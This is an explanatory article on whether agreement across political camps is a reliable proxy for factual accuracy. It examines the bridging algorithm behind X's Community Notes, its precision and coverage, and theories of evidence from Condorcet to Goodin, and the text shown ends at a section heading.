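# Whether cross-partisan agreement is a reliable proxy for factual accuracy

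## What does it mean to use cross-partisan agreement as a proxy for accuracy?

Cross-partisan agreement means that people from opposed political camps endorse the same statement. Some online platforms take it as a sign that a statement is good information. The largest system to do so is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections to posts, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a correction to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. No editor rules on whether the correction is true. The system instead uses agreement, which is easy to observe, as a proxy for accuracy, which is hard to observe.

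### A rumour about Air Force One

On 5 July 2024, at about the time Air Force One landed in Delaware, posts began to spread on X claiming that President Joe Biden was having a medical emergency on board. ABC News' *Online reports falsely claim Biden suffered a ‘medical emergency’* reports that the posts offered no evidence. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, also claimed that the press had lost access to the plane. Both claims were false. As evidence, PolitiFact's *False claims that President Joe Biden suffered a July 5 medical emergency* notes that journalists had full access during the flight and reported no emergency, and that a video shows Biden leaving the plane unassisted.

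X's volunteers, whom it calls contributors, proposed notes on several of these posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), a page on a website that republishes X's public data, shows the history of one. At 21:07 UTC on 6 July, a contributor wrote "Biden did not have a medical emergency on Air Force One" and linked to an Associated Press fact-check. At first, only other contributors could see the note. The archive lists its first rating 51 minutes later and 13 more over the next four and a half hours. At 04:13 UTC, about seven hours after it was written, the note reached the status "Currently Rated Helpful" and became a published note, which X shows to all users.

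Raters choose between "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and can tick reasons. One rater, whose answers appear in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), judged another note on the same rumour to be clear, well sourced, free of biased language and relevant to the claim. Raters can tick "incorrect" as a fault, but the list of merits has no matching entry for "accurate". They are therefore judging helpfulness, and accuracy is only one part of that judgement.

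In a counter-note on one of these posts, a contributor argued against correcting it because a White House denial and later footage of Biden walking off the plane did not disprove an emergency during the flight. Raters rejected the counter-note, which Birdwatch Archive lists as "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Loomer's own post did get a published note. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), a critical report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that the note appeared nearly 16 hours after the post and drew 661,100 views, compared with 23.3 million for the post.

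Many proposed notes never become visible to ordinary users. In September 2024, an anonymous account with 3.1 million followers helped spread the false claim that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. According to a Washington Post analysis published in The Spokesman-Review as *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods. The falsehoods are winning* (2024), four days passed before a contributor proposed a note. The note cited five articles and forum posts and said that police and city officials had debunked the story. At the end of October, its status was still "Needs More Ratings", so ordinary users could not see it, and the post had some 5 million views.

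That status covers two situations, as *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of X's data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, shows. Some notes have too few raters. Others have plenty of ratings, perhaps mostly favourable ones, but the support comes from one side of the political spectrum. X's public display looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether an unpublished note met with disagreement or only inattention.

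### Why platforms want such a proxy

Many people do not trust professional fact-checkers. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff described the system, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. Professional checking is slow and expensive, and a small staff of experts cannot keep pace with claims that many accounts repeat at once. A volunteer system also avoids the need for a central arbiter. Keith Coleman, then Twitter's vice president of product, wrote that people liked notes to be in "the community's voice" and not the company's (quoted in Poynter, 2022).

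Some evidence suggests that people accept this approach. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users about notes chosen by their method and notes chosen by simpler baselines. Democrats found the method's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten.

But these are reasons to expect that people will tolerate a correction or that a platform can afford to produce it, not reasons to think it is true. A source can be wrong even if both camps trust it, and it doesn't need the trust of both to be right.

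The advantages in speed and independence are also smaller than they look. The note on the Air Force One rumour cited a professional fact-check, so someone at a news agency had already done the slow work of checking it. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the think tank ISD, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and the appearance of a helpful note.

### From Birdwatch to Community Notes

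Twitter began the pilot, called Birdwatch, on 25 January 2021 with a limited group of users in the United States. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", regardless of who the raters were. On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this majority rule with one that requires agreement between raters who have tended to disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies the effects of that change. Published notes became visible to the American public in October 2022 according to Poynter, or in November according to the R Street Institute. Twitter renamed the program Community Notes that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. X extended the system to the rest of the world during 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its partnership with third-party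 fact-checkers in the United States and turned to its own notes model (*Get Noted*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes on X, though human raters still decide which ones appear. By March 2026 X's enrolment data covered 1.4 million participants.

### Bridging, balanced crowds and the standard of comparison

The rule Twitter adopted in 2022 is an example of bridging, which ranks or selects items by how well they do across groups that usually disagree, rather than by total approval. Suppose 90 people from one camp all approve a note and 10 from the other all reject it. The note has 90% approval and passes the old 84% rule, but a bridging method holds it back because all of its support comes from one camp. An item's score under such a method is its bridged rating. To calculate it, X infers the camps from past ratings and doesn't ask anyone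 for a party affiliation.

Researchers often instead study a balanced crowd, averaging the accuracy ratings of a panel of laypeople with equal numbers from each party. Panel members rate the accuracy of items chosen for them, whereas contributors on X choose what to rate and judge how helpful it is. If Democrats rate a headline's accuracy 6 out of 7 and Republicans rate it 2, the average is 4, the same as if both parties had rated it 4. A balanced crowd can therefore produce a verdict on a claim that completely splits the parties, while a bridging method would produce none. Good results for balanced crowds may therefore not apply to Community Notes.

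Testing either method requires a reference standard, which is an independent judgement of accuracy to compare its results with. Fact-checkers or subject experts usually provide this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted a note as accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, cited a reputable source and matched an independent fact-check. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* summarises a study of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, whose reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist.

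Neither standard is the truth itself. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are partisan will not accept their verdict as proof that the crowd was right. Scoring notes against fact-checks can also be circular, since a note that repeats a fact-check will match it.

### Two kinds of error

Cross-partisan agreement can fail as a proxy for accuracy when opposed camps agree on something false or fail to agree on something true. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It sorts 1,000 notes, 600 of them accurate, by whether the camps agree that they are helpful.

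| | The camps agree | The camps do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate note | 95 notes, correctly accepted (the note on Air Force One) | 505 notes, wrongly left out (the note on Springfield) |
| Inaccurate note | 5 notes, wrongly accepted (a mistake that both camps share) | 395 notes, correctly left out (a draft note on a protest in Boston) |

The Boston case shows that a false note can spread even when it is correctly denied approval. In autumn 2025 a contributor drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of large crowds was from 2017. The video was actually from that October's "No Kings" protest. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and according to the Columbia Journalism Review, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which has since been deleted.

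Precision is the share of accepted items that are accurate. In the table it is 95 out of 100, or 95%. Coverage, which statisticians also call recall, is the share of the available accurate items that the method accepts. Here it is 95 out of 600, or about 16%. The method has excellent precision even though it misses most of the accurate items. If a lower bar led it to accept 700 notes, 550 of them accurate, precision would fall to 79% and coverage would rise to 92%.

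Precision also has to be compared with a baseline. In the example, 60% of the notes are accurate, so accepting notes at random would give a precision of about 60%, and 95% is a large improvement. If 94% of the notes were accurate, a precision of 95% would be almost no evidence that agreement is a useful filter.

Bridging can approve inaccurate notes and reject accurate ones, for different reasons. Wojcik and colleagues warned at the outset that a note with weak sources may appeal to people because it fits assumptions they already hold. Bridging guards against this when only one camp holds the assumption, but not when both do. Accurate notes can fail because too few people look at them, or because they are badly written or sound combative, which leads raters to dismiss the information. They can also fail because the subject itself divides raters. This seems to have happened with a false rumour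 about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, where none of the 60 notes DiResta examined in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reached "helpful" status.

Twitter chose deliberately between these errors. Wojcik and colleagues write that they valued precision over coverage because showing low-quality notes to more people would risk harming the community and the company's reputation. Bertani and colleagues found the expected drop in coverage, with bridging giving a definite status to a smaller share of notes than the majority rule did.

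Agreement can also lapse while the facts stay the same. In March 2025 a contributor wrote a note correcting a post that claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. Raters got the note published within about three hours. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its published status, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the reversal. Either way, a study of published notes can give different answers depending on the day researchers download the data.

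### Reliable for what?

Whether cross-partisan agreement is reliable depends on what it is used for. For a platform that attaches corrections to other people's posts, the biggest risk is attaching a false one, so it needs high precision and can tolerate gaps in coverage. A reader who assumes that a post without a note is sound depends on coverage, and would have been misled about Springfield. A platform that wants notes to replace its fact-checkers entirely needs both precision and coverage within the first hours after a post appears, when most people see it.

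The main danger in training a language model on bridged ratings is that the developer might treat all unpublished notes as bad examples. The 505 accurate notes in the table would then get the same label as the 395 inaccurate ones, and the model could learn to avoid true statements that divide people.

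## How does a bridging algorithm turn ratings into a verdict?

Community Notes calculates its bridged ratings by matrix factorisation, a technique best known from recommender systems. It starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, which is mostly empty because each person rates only a few notes. It then looks for a handful of numbers per rater and per note that together reproduce the ratings people gave. Streaming services use such numbers to find films that suit one customer's taste, while Community Notes uses them to find notes that people with opposite tastes both like.

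### Predicting a rating

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that rater u gives to note n as:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is the same for every rating and reflects how readily raters choose "helpful". The rater intercept, i_u, measures one rater's leniency. Someone who approves of nearly everything has a high intercept, and their approval is weak evidence about any particular note.

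The product f_u · f_n represents the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the same line of disagreement. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. For a note at −0.5, the product adds 0.4 to the predicted rating if the rater is at −0.8 and subtracts 0.4 if the rater is at +0.8.

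The remaining term, the note intercept i_n, is the note's bridged rating. It is the part of the note's approval that neither lenient raters nor raters who share the note's viewpoint explain.

The software infers the line from which users have rated notes alike, and reversing the sign of every factor would not change its predictions. Bertani and colleagues caution that the factors may capture disagreements other than partisan ones. Meta (2025), which built its own notes system on X's algorithm, gives an example in which Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos as helpful and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. None of the five appears, because Alex and Harshita have no record of disagreeing. If all three rate a sixth note as helpful, it is more likely to appear.

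### Fitting the numbers

The software chooses all these numbers together, by making the following total as small as possible over all the ratings:

Σ (r actual − r predicted)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the squared error, which grows when predictions miss the ratings people gave. The other two parts penalize large values, which keeps a note with few ratings from getting an extreme score by chance. This was a danger in the pilot, where the median note had four ratings. Wojcik and colleagues therefore used only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had made at least ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. They also used a single dimension of disagreement, because a second one barely improved predictions on ratings held back for testing.

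The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the fit attributes as much approval as it can to the raters' viewpoints, which the factors represent, before attributing it to the note's general appeal, which the intercept represents. A note gets a high intercept only when raters at different points on the line approve of it.

In the original version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became "Currently Rated Helpful", and one at −0.08 or below became "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings". The upper threshold was high, since even an intercept of 0.30 put a note in the top 6% in spring 2022.

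### A worked example

Suppose that μ is 0.5, that all rater intercepts are zero, and that raters form two camps, one at −0.8 and one at +0.8. Leave the penalties out for now. If the first camp finds a note helpful and the second does not, the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.5 + i_n − 0.8 f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n + 0.8 f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0, and subtracting them gives f_n = −0.625. Viewpoint explains all of the note's approval, so X does not publish the note. If both camps find the note helpful, the right side of both equations is 1, which gives i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. The note then passes because i_n is above the 0.40 threshold.

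Neither equation includes the size of the camps, so ninety supporters and ten opponents give the same intercept as fifty of each. In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5. The table applies that rule to five invented notes, each with 90 raters in the first camp and 10 in the second.

| Approval in first camp | Approval in second camp | Overall approval | Old 84% rule | Note intercept | Note factor | Bridging rule |
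|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | Published | 0 | −0.625 | Not published |
| 100% | 60% | 96% | Published | 0.30 | −0.25 | Not published |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Not published | 0.30 | 0 | Not published |
| 100% | 80% | 98% | Published | 0.40 | −0.125 | Published |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Published | 0.50 | 0 | Published |

The third note fails even though four in five people on each side like it. At least with this threshold, bridging requires much more than majority support on both sides.

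The penalties matter most when one camp has not rated a note. Suppose that only the camp at −0.8 has rated it, and that everyone in that camp finds it helpful. This gives one equation with two unknowns, i_n − 0.8 f_n = 0.5. An intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0 fit the ratings perfectly, but so do an intercept of 0 and a factor of −0.625, so the penalties determine the solution. The first solution has a penalty of 0.15 × 0.5², or 0.038, and the second has a penalty of 0.03 × 0.625², or 0.012. The perfect fit with the lowest total penalty lies between them, with an intercept of about 0.12 and a factor of about −0.48. If the two penalties were equally weighted, the intercept would be about 0.30. The heavier penalty on the intercept therefore keeps the note well short of publication until people from the other camp rate it.

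These figures illustrate the mechanism and should not be used to predict the outcome for a real note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a μ of 0.17, not 0.5, when the model is fitted to X's full data, even though 59.6% of the ratings are "helpful". The penalty pulls μ towards zero as well, so the other terms have to make up the difference.

### Filtering the raters

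The first fit produces only provisional verdicts. The software then scores each rater by how often their ratings match those verdicts, and drops anyone who matches less than 66% of the time. To stop people from copying a known result, Wojcik and colleagues counted only early ratings, initially the first five a note received within 48 hours. They also dropped the ratings of people who had written too many unhelpful notes. The filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. A second fit on the remaining ratings produced the final verdicts.

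The filter removes careless and hostile raters by comparing their ratings with the crowd's rather than with the facts, so a careful rater who keeps marking down popular but false notes will lose standing. Careful raters who remain get no extra weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a variant of the factorisation to address this.

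### What the deployed version has changed

X still uses the same equation with the same two penalties. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists what X has added, including separate models for particular topics and groups, minimum levels of helpful ratings, and a limit on the note factor. A published note's factor must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would rule out the first note in the table even if its intercept were high. Each model still has only one line of disagreement, although Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence for a second in 212.9 million ratings.

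According to Community Notes' documentation in *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a "Core" model handles notes rated mainly in countries where the program is well established, and an "Expansion" model covers newer areas. Each topic model runs on the notes about one subject and skips the rater filter, which would leave it with too few ratings.

The same document describes a second way to reject a note, which involves no factorisation of its own. It requires at least three raters on each side of the line. The note becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if the average rating is 0.4 or lower on each side and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or lower. Averages of 0.35 and 0.20, for example, would be enough. This rule compares two camps directly, whereas the main model allows for raters at any point on the line.

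Another addition addresses accuracy by raising the threshold a note must meet when the tag "incorrect" is surprisingly common among raters the model predicted were unlikely to use it. A strong enough signal blocks the note.

The rule for authors has changed less. Wojcik and colleagues required at least five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a later page of documentation, describes an equivalent test, which subtracts five times the share of an author's notes that became "not helpful" from the share that became "helpful" and requires a result of at least zero. More recent changes may go further. According to a 2025 public comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

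X publishes both the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check that the system works as described. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that a rerun of the public code gave 99.8% of notes the same status as X had. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted only the basic equation, without the later additions. In their fit, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time, while the note factor alone did no better than chance at separating the two groups. The system therefore still largely separates published notes from rejected ones by the intercept. These checks confirm that X applies its own rules, but they don't test whether the rules pick out accurate notes.

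### Where truth enters

The equation doesn't use the text of a note, the source it cites or the post it corrects, so two notes with the same ratings from the same people get the same verdict, whatever they claim. If the last note in the table, which everyone likes, were false, its ratings would still all be 1, its intercept would still be 0.5, and X would still publish it. The first note's intercept would still be 0 if that note were true.

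Accuracy can therefore affect the outcome only if raters recognise it and rate accordingly. The rule on "incorrect" tags comes closest to a test of truth, but it too depends on what raters believe.

The case for the method therefore has to rest on evidence about the notes it selects.

### What the original survey tested

Wojcik and colleagues tested their method on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. After a pilot survey, they surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a post that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading, while others saw the same post with its note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a summary of the post's main claim. A third group saw the post and the note and judged how helpful the note was.

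In the second wave, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old supermajority rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same reduction as across all notes in the survey, so the old rule added nothing on this measure. In the third wave, notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement by 26%.

The 41% and 22% reductions are relative. The unweighted models in the paper imply that agreement fell from about 32% of respondents to 21% for bridged notes, and from about 23% to 20% for supermajority notes. The starting points differ because the notes selected under the two rules were on different posts, and more people already believed the posts in the bridged set. Part of the gap between 41% and 22% may therefore come from differences in the posts rather than in the quality of the notes.

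The researchers also used the second wave to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to look better than it is. The 26% from the third wave is the safer estimate because they had settled on the algorithm by then. But that wave included no supermajority notes for comparison. It included notes with scores of 0.30 or higher, some of which were below the threshold for publication.

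Wojcik and colleagues describe their selected notes as "objectively informative", meaning that the notes help readers better understand the core claims of a misleading post, though readers could easily take the phrase to mean accurate. They measure this by whether readers agree with the post less. They did not use fact-checkers as a reference standard for either the posts or the notes. A persuasive but false note on a true post would also have reduced agreement and counted as a success.

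The survey could not measure how often the method selects false notes, because the researchers removed those they recognised. For ethical reasons, they took out three notes with factual errors before each of the two main waves. For the third wave, they started with 103 notes that the algorithm had scored at 0.30 or higher, cut these to 49 for other reasons, and then removed the three with errors. The sample is tiny, and some of its notes would not have qualified for publication, but it shows that false notes could score well.

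The result also depends on what people are asked. Notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect some people accept a correction but still feel the post expresses a larger truth.

Agreement among raters also did not carry over fully to the public. In the third wave, 78% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 48% of Republicans. The notes still reduced belief in the posts by similar amounts in both parties, with no statistically significant difference. In a later experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. This is good evidence that the notes influence people. That influence is valuable if the notes are accurate, but the experiments do not establish their accuracy.

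### Did the switch from majority rule improve the notes?

Bertani and colleagues compared notes from the eight months before the February 2022 change with notes from the seven months after it. They drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten independent evaluators judge each one as helpful or not helpful. A note's score is the percentage of evaluators who found it helpful minus the percentage who did not, so it can range from −100 to +100.

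The mean score was 15.5 before the change and 28.8 after it, meaning the average note won over about 58% of its evaluators in the first period and 64% in the second. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time even if the two periods did not really differ, so the result is compatible with either a modest improvement or none.

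Even a clear difference would not have shown that bridging selects better notes than majority rule did. The researchers drew the notes without regard to their status, so the sample mostly reflects what contributors wrote, not what the algorithm chose to publish. It can show whether people wrote better notes after the change. The evaluators also judged the notes' helpfulness, as raters on the platform do, rather than their accuracy.

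The study found clearer changes in how contributors behaved. Before the switch, they fell into two camps that approved of their own side's notes and rejected the other's. Afterwards this division weakened, although negative ratings became more common, rising from 32% to 39% of the relationships between raters and authors that the researchers could classify. The pattern held among people who were active in both periods, so newcomers do not explain all of it. Bertani and colleagues think contributors adapted to the new rule, which a banner in the rating screen had explained, but they say other changes on the platform at the time could have played a part.

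If contributors did adapt, their ratings are harder to use as evidence. Some may have started to judge notes more fairly and others may have learned to predict what the other side would accept, but the ratings would look the same either way.

### Other ways to measure bridging

Some platforms reward agreement across a divide without using matrix factorisation. Polis, a platform for public consultation on policy, groups participants by how they vote and multiplies the groups' approval rates. Wojcik and colleagues call the result group-informed consensus. Remesh, another consultation platform, usually starts with groups its organisers specify in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and takes the lowest approval rate among them.

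These formulas can score the same votes differently. In the worked example, the note approved by 80% of both camps and the note approved by 100% of one camp and 60% of the other have the same intercept, 0.30. If the camps were groups on Polis, the first note would score 0.64 and the second 0.60. On Remesh, they would score 0.80 and 0.60. Meta has moved away from X's formula and now combines a count of helpful ratings with a separate measure of whether those ratings come from people who have disagreed before.

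Polis and Remesh share a weakness: both depend on a single division of participants into groups. People who disagree about taxes may agree about immigration, and a single split can miss this. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) proposes using many splits instead. Each statement in a discussion divides participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. The method checks how well a given statement does on both sides of every division and averages the results.

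Pairwise disagreement is one of two measures used by Blair and colleagues. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it calculates the share of all statements on which the two vote differently. The score rises with the number of such pairs and with how much they differ. Neither this measure nor Community Notes sorts people into fixed groups, but Community Notes places everyone on one line, while pairwise disagreement compares people directly. Both use only votes, and Blair and colleagues describe their approach as "deliberately agnostic to semantic content".

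One test of the two new measures used a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. Forty-seven percent approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, and both measures ranked him first. The Polis method ranked him 11th because of where it happened to draw the lines between groups. Its top candidate was Arlette Laguiller, whose support was more concentrated.

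The new measures also handled missing votes better. The researchers deleted votes from the French data and compared the resulting rankings with the originals. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained, and in the median Polis discussion they studied, participants had cast about 15% of the possible votes. In a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the Polis method and the two new measures each ranked a different comment first.

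## When is agreement between opposed groups evidence of truth?

Bridging can pick out accurate notes only if agreement between camps depends on accuracy. The usual argument that it does is that people who follow different news sources and hope for different outcomes should make different mistakes. When both camps endorse the same statement, a bias that only one camp holds can't explain their agreement. The best remaining explanation is that the statement is true and that people on both sides could tell.

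Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians and philosophers have examined versions of the argument that agreement between opposed groups is evidence of truth, usually with juries or scientists in mind. Most accept that such agreement can be evidence, but they disagree about what conditions the groups must meet.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known version of this question comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published an essay on group decisions in 1785. As Swetz and Barnett explain in *Mathematical Treasures* (2020), he wanted to find out when people could be sufficiently sure that the decisions of juries and voters were correct.

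Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

If jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises quickly with the size of the jury. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 jurors, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. When each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury is right about 2% of the time, and the group would do better to let one member decide.

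Condorcet knew that real groups might not fit these assumptions. He repeatedly wrote that voters' competence matters more than any other feature of a voting system, according to Urken (2008) in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*. He also discussed members who influence each other's votes or vote in bad faith, and counting the majority vote among a group of relatives as a single vote. Bridging treats political camps a little like those relatives. In the previous section's simplified example, ninety supporters from one camp counted for no more than fifty.

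### Why a large crowd may hold few independent opinions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why people who vote in secret and never talk to each other may still not be independent in the sense the theorem needs. Two raters who have never met can make the same error because they read the same false report, which is then a common cause of their votes. Shared concepts, shared habits of reasoning, and anything else that influences several voters at once can have the same effect.

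One way to repair Condorcet's jury theorem is to hold fixed the common causes of people's votes. Among questions on which everyone has read the same misleading report, one person's error no longer makes another's more likely, so their votes are independent. But people are probably wrong more often than right on those questions, which violates the theorem's assumption that voters are competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. Holding more common causes fixed therefore makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people are always competent.

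A later theorem by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for this, assuming only that people are competent more often than they are incompetent, by any given margin. Accuracy still rises with group size, but towards a limit below 100%. That limit is the probability that the evidence points people towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points them in no direction.

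Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being right on each of nine questions, and a 30% chance on a tenth, where the evidence is misleading. One person is then right 66% of the time on average. The majority view in a very large group is right about 90% of the time, and adding more people can't raise it above 90%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong about the tenth question. Extra raters cancel out individual mistakes, but they can't correct misleading evidence that they all rely on.

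Requiring agreement between opposed camps protects against shared sources of error that affect only one camp, such as a partisan broadcaster. It offers much less protection against those that affect both, such as a faulty news agency report or a convincing fake video.

### How much should agreement change a reader's mind?

Jury theorems describe how often a group is right. A reader who sees that two camps have endorsed a statement has a slightly different question, which is how much more likely the statement has become. The likelihood ratio answers it. Write A for the event that the first camp endorses the statement, and B for the event that the second camp does:

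LR = P(A and B | true) / P(A and B | false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that both camps endorse the statement if it is true, divided by the probability that both endorse it if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that the statement is true after the agreement are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Agreement is therefore evidence for the statement if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

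Now assume that the camps are independent given the truth. This means that, once it is settled whether the statement is true, one camp's verdict reveals nothing more about the other's. Each joint probability is then a product, and the ratio splits into one factor for each camp:

LR = [P(A | true) / P(A | false)] × [P(B | true) / P(B | false)]

Each factor measures how well one camp tells true statements from false ones, and no term measures how much the camps dislike each other. Their opposition matters mainly because it makes the independence assumption more believable.

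The table shows three invented cases. The figures in the last two columns apply if 60% of all notes are accurate, as in the invented example in the first section.

| Case | Camp A endorses true / false notes | Camp B endorses true / false notes | Both endorse true / false notes | Likelihood ratio | Chance a note is true if both endorse it | Chance if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps discerning | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.64 / 0.09 | 7.1 | 91% | 37% |
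| Truth unwelcome to camp B | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 1.3 | 67% | 59% |
| Error shared by both camps | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.18 | 22% | 73% |

Agreement is good evidence of truth when both camps are discerning. Each camp endorses almost a third of false notes, but the two rarely endorse the same false note. Agreement raises the chance that a note is true from 60% to 91%.

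When the truth is unwelcome to camp B, agreement is very weak evidence that a note is true. Lack of agreement is even weaker evidence that it is false, because the camps fail to agree on 92% of the true notes and 94% of the false ones. Requiring agreement also discards good evidence. Camp A is eight times as likely to endorse a true note as a false one, so its endorsement alone would raise the chance that a note is true to 92%. Requiring camp B's endorsement as well lowers that chance to 67% and cuts the share of true notes accepted from 80% to 8%. A later section covers how often this happens to real corrections.

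When both camps share an error, a note that both endorse is probably false, and a note that fails to win agreement is more likely to be true than one picked at random.

A platform can only partly tell from its ratings which of these cases it is in. In the example, discerning camps both endorse 42% of all notes, compared with the 36% expected if their verdicts were unrelated, because both camps respond to the truth. But camps that share an error also agree more often than chance would produce, on 25% of notes instead of 21%. Camps agree less often than chance only where the truth is unwelcome to one of them, on 7% of notes instead of 16%. Ratings can therefore show that camps are diverging, but when camps agree more often than chance, the ratings look much the same whether truth or a shared mistake is responsible. Someone has to check the notes against a reference standard to tell which it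 is.

A high average can also hide the problem. Suppose that 70% of a platform's notes fall under the first case in the table, 25% under the second and 5% under the third. Overall precision would be 87%, but precision on the subjects where both camps share an error would be only 22%. Those subjects would produce almost a quarter of all the false notes the platform accepted.

All these figures assume that the camps' judgments are independent given the truth, which is a strong assumption. A second camp adds evidence by making different mistakes from the first. Suppose the discerning camps always endorse the same notes. They then jointly endorse 80% of true notes and 30% of false ones, so the ratio drops from 7.1 to 2.7, the same as for one camp alone. If instead their mistakes overlap so little that they jointly endorse only 2% of false notes, but still 64% of true ones, the ratio rises to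 32.

### Endorsing what one would rather deny

In *The Epistemic Benefits of Multiple Biased Observers*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2006) argues that biased judges have a particular value because a report that goes against its author's known bias deserves considerable confidence. List (2006), in his *Introduction* to the same journal issue, gives the example of a scientist sympathetic to the tobacco industry who warns that smoking is seriously dangerous.

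Suppose a scientist is very reluctant to report bad news and almost never makes it up. To use invented numbers, the scientist would report a danger 30% of the time if smoking were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe. A warning from this scientist multiplies the odds of danger by 30, the ratio of those two probabilities. A reassurance multiplies the odds by about 0.7, a much smaller change, because the scientist would probably have offered one either way. Goodin describes such reports as potentially decisive in one direction only, which is why he wants several observers with distinct biases.

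The best argument for giving weight to cross-partisan agreement is probably that it includes approval from the side a claim embarrasses. If a note embarrasses a Democratic politician, approval from Democrats is much stronger evidence that the note is accurate than approval from Republicans, who have a partisan reason to approve it even if it is wrong.

Agreement was worth so little in the case where the truth was unwelcome to camp B because camp B in the table endorses 60% of false notes. Like Goodin's observers, it is reluctant to accept true notes that hurt it, but it also welcomes false notes that help it. Pooling the two kinds of note hides how informative its endorsement is when a note hurts it. Suppose camp B endorses 10% of the true notes that hurt it and only 1% of the false ones. Its endorsement of such a note then multiplies the odds that the note is true by 10. Camp B's approval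 can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on whom the note hurts.

The matrix factorisation behind Community Notes captures some of this, because unexpected approval tends to raise a note's intercept more than expected approval does. But its only information about whose interests a note harms comes from the ratings.

Goodin's argument requires observers to share the same fundamental standards of evidence. If one camp thinks that official statistics are fabricated, its refusal to endorse a note based on them is weak evidence about the note's accuracy. The argument also requires the observers' biases to be known and distinct. Many factual mistakes don't obviously favor either side, so neither camp has a partisan reason to reject them.

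### When knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus

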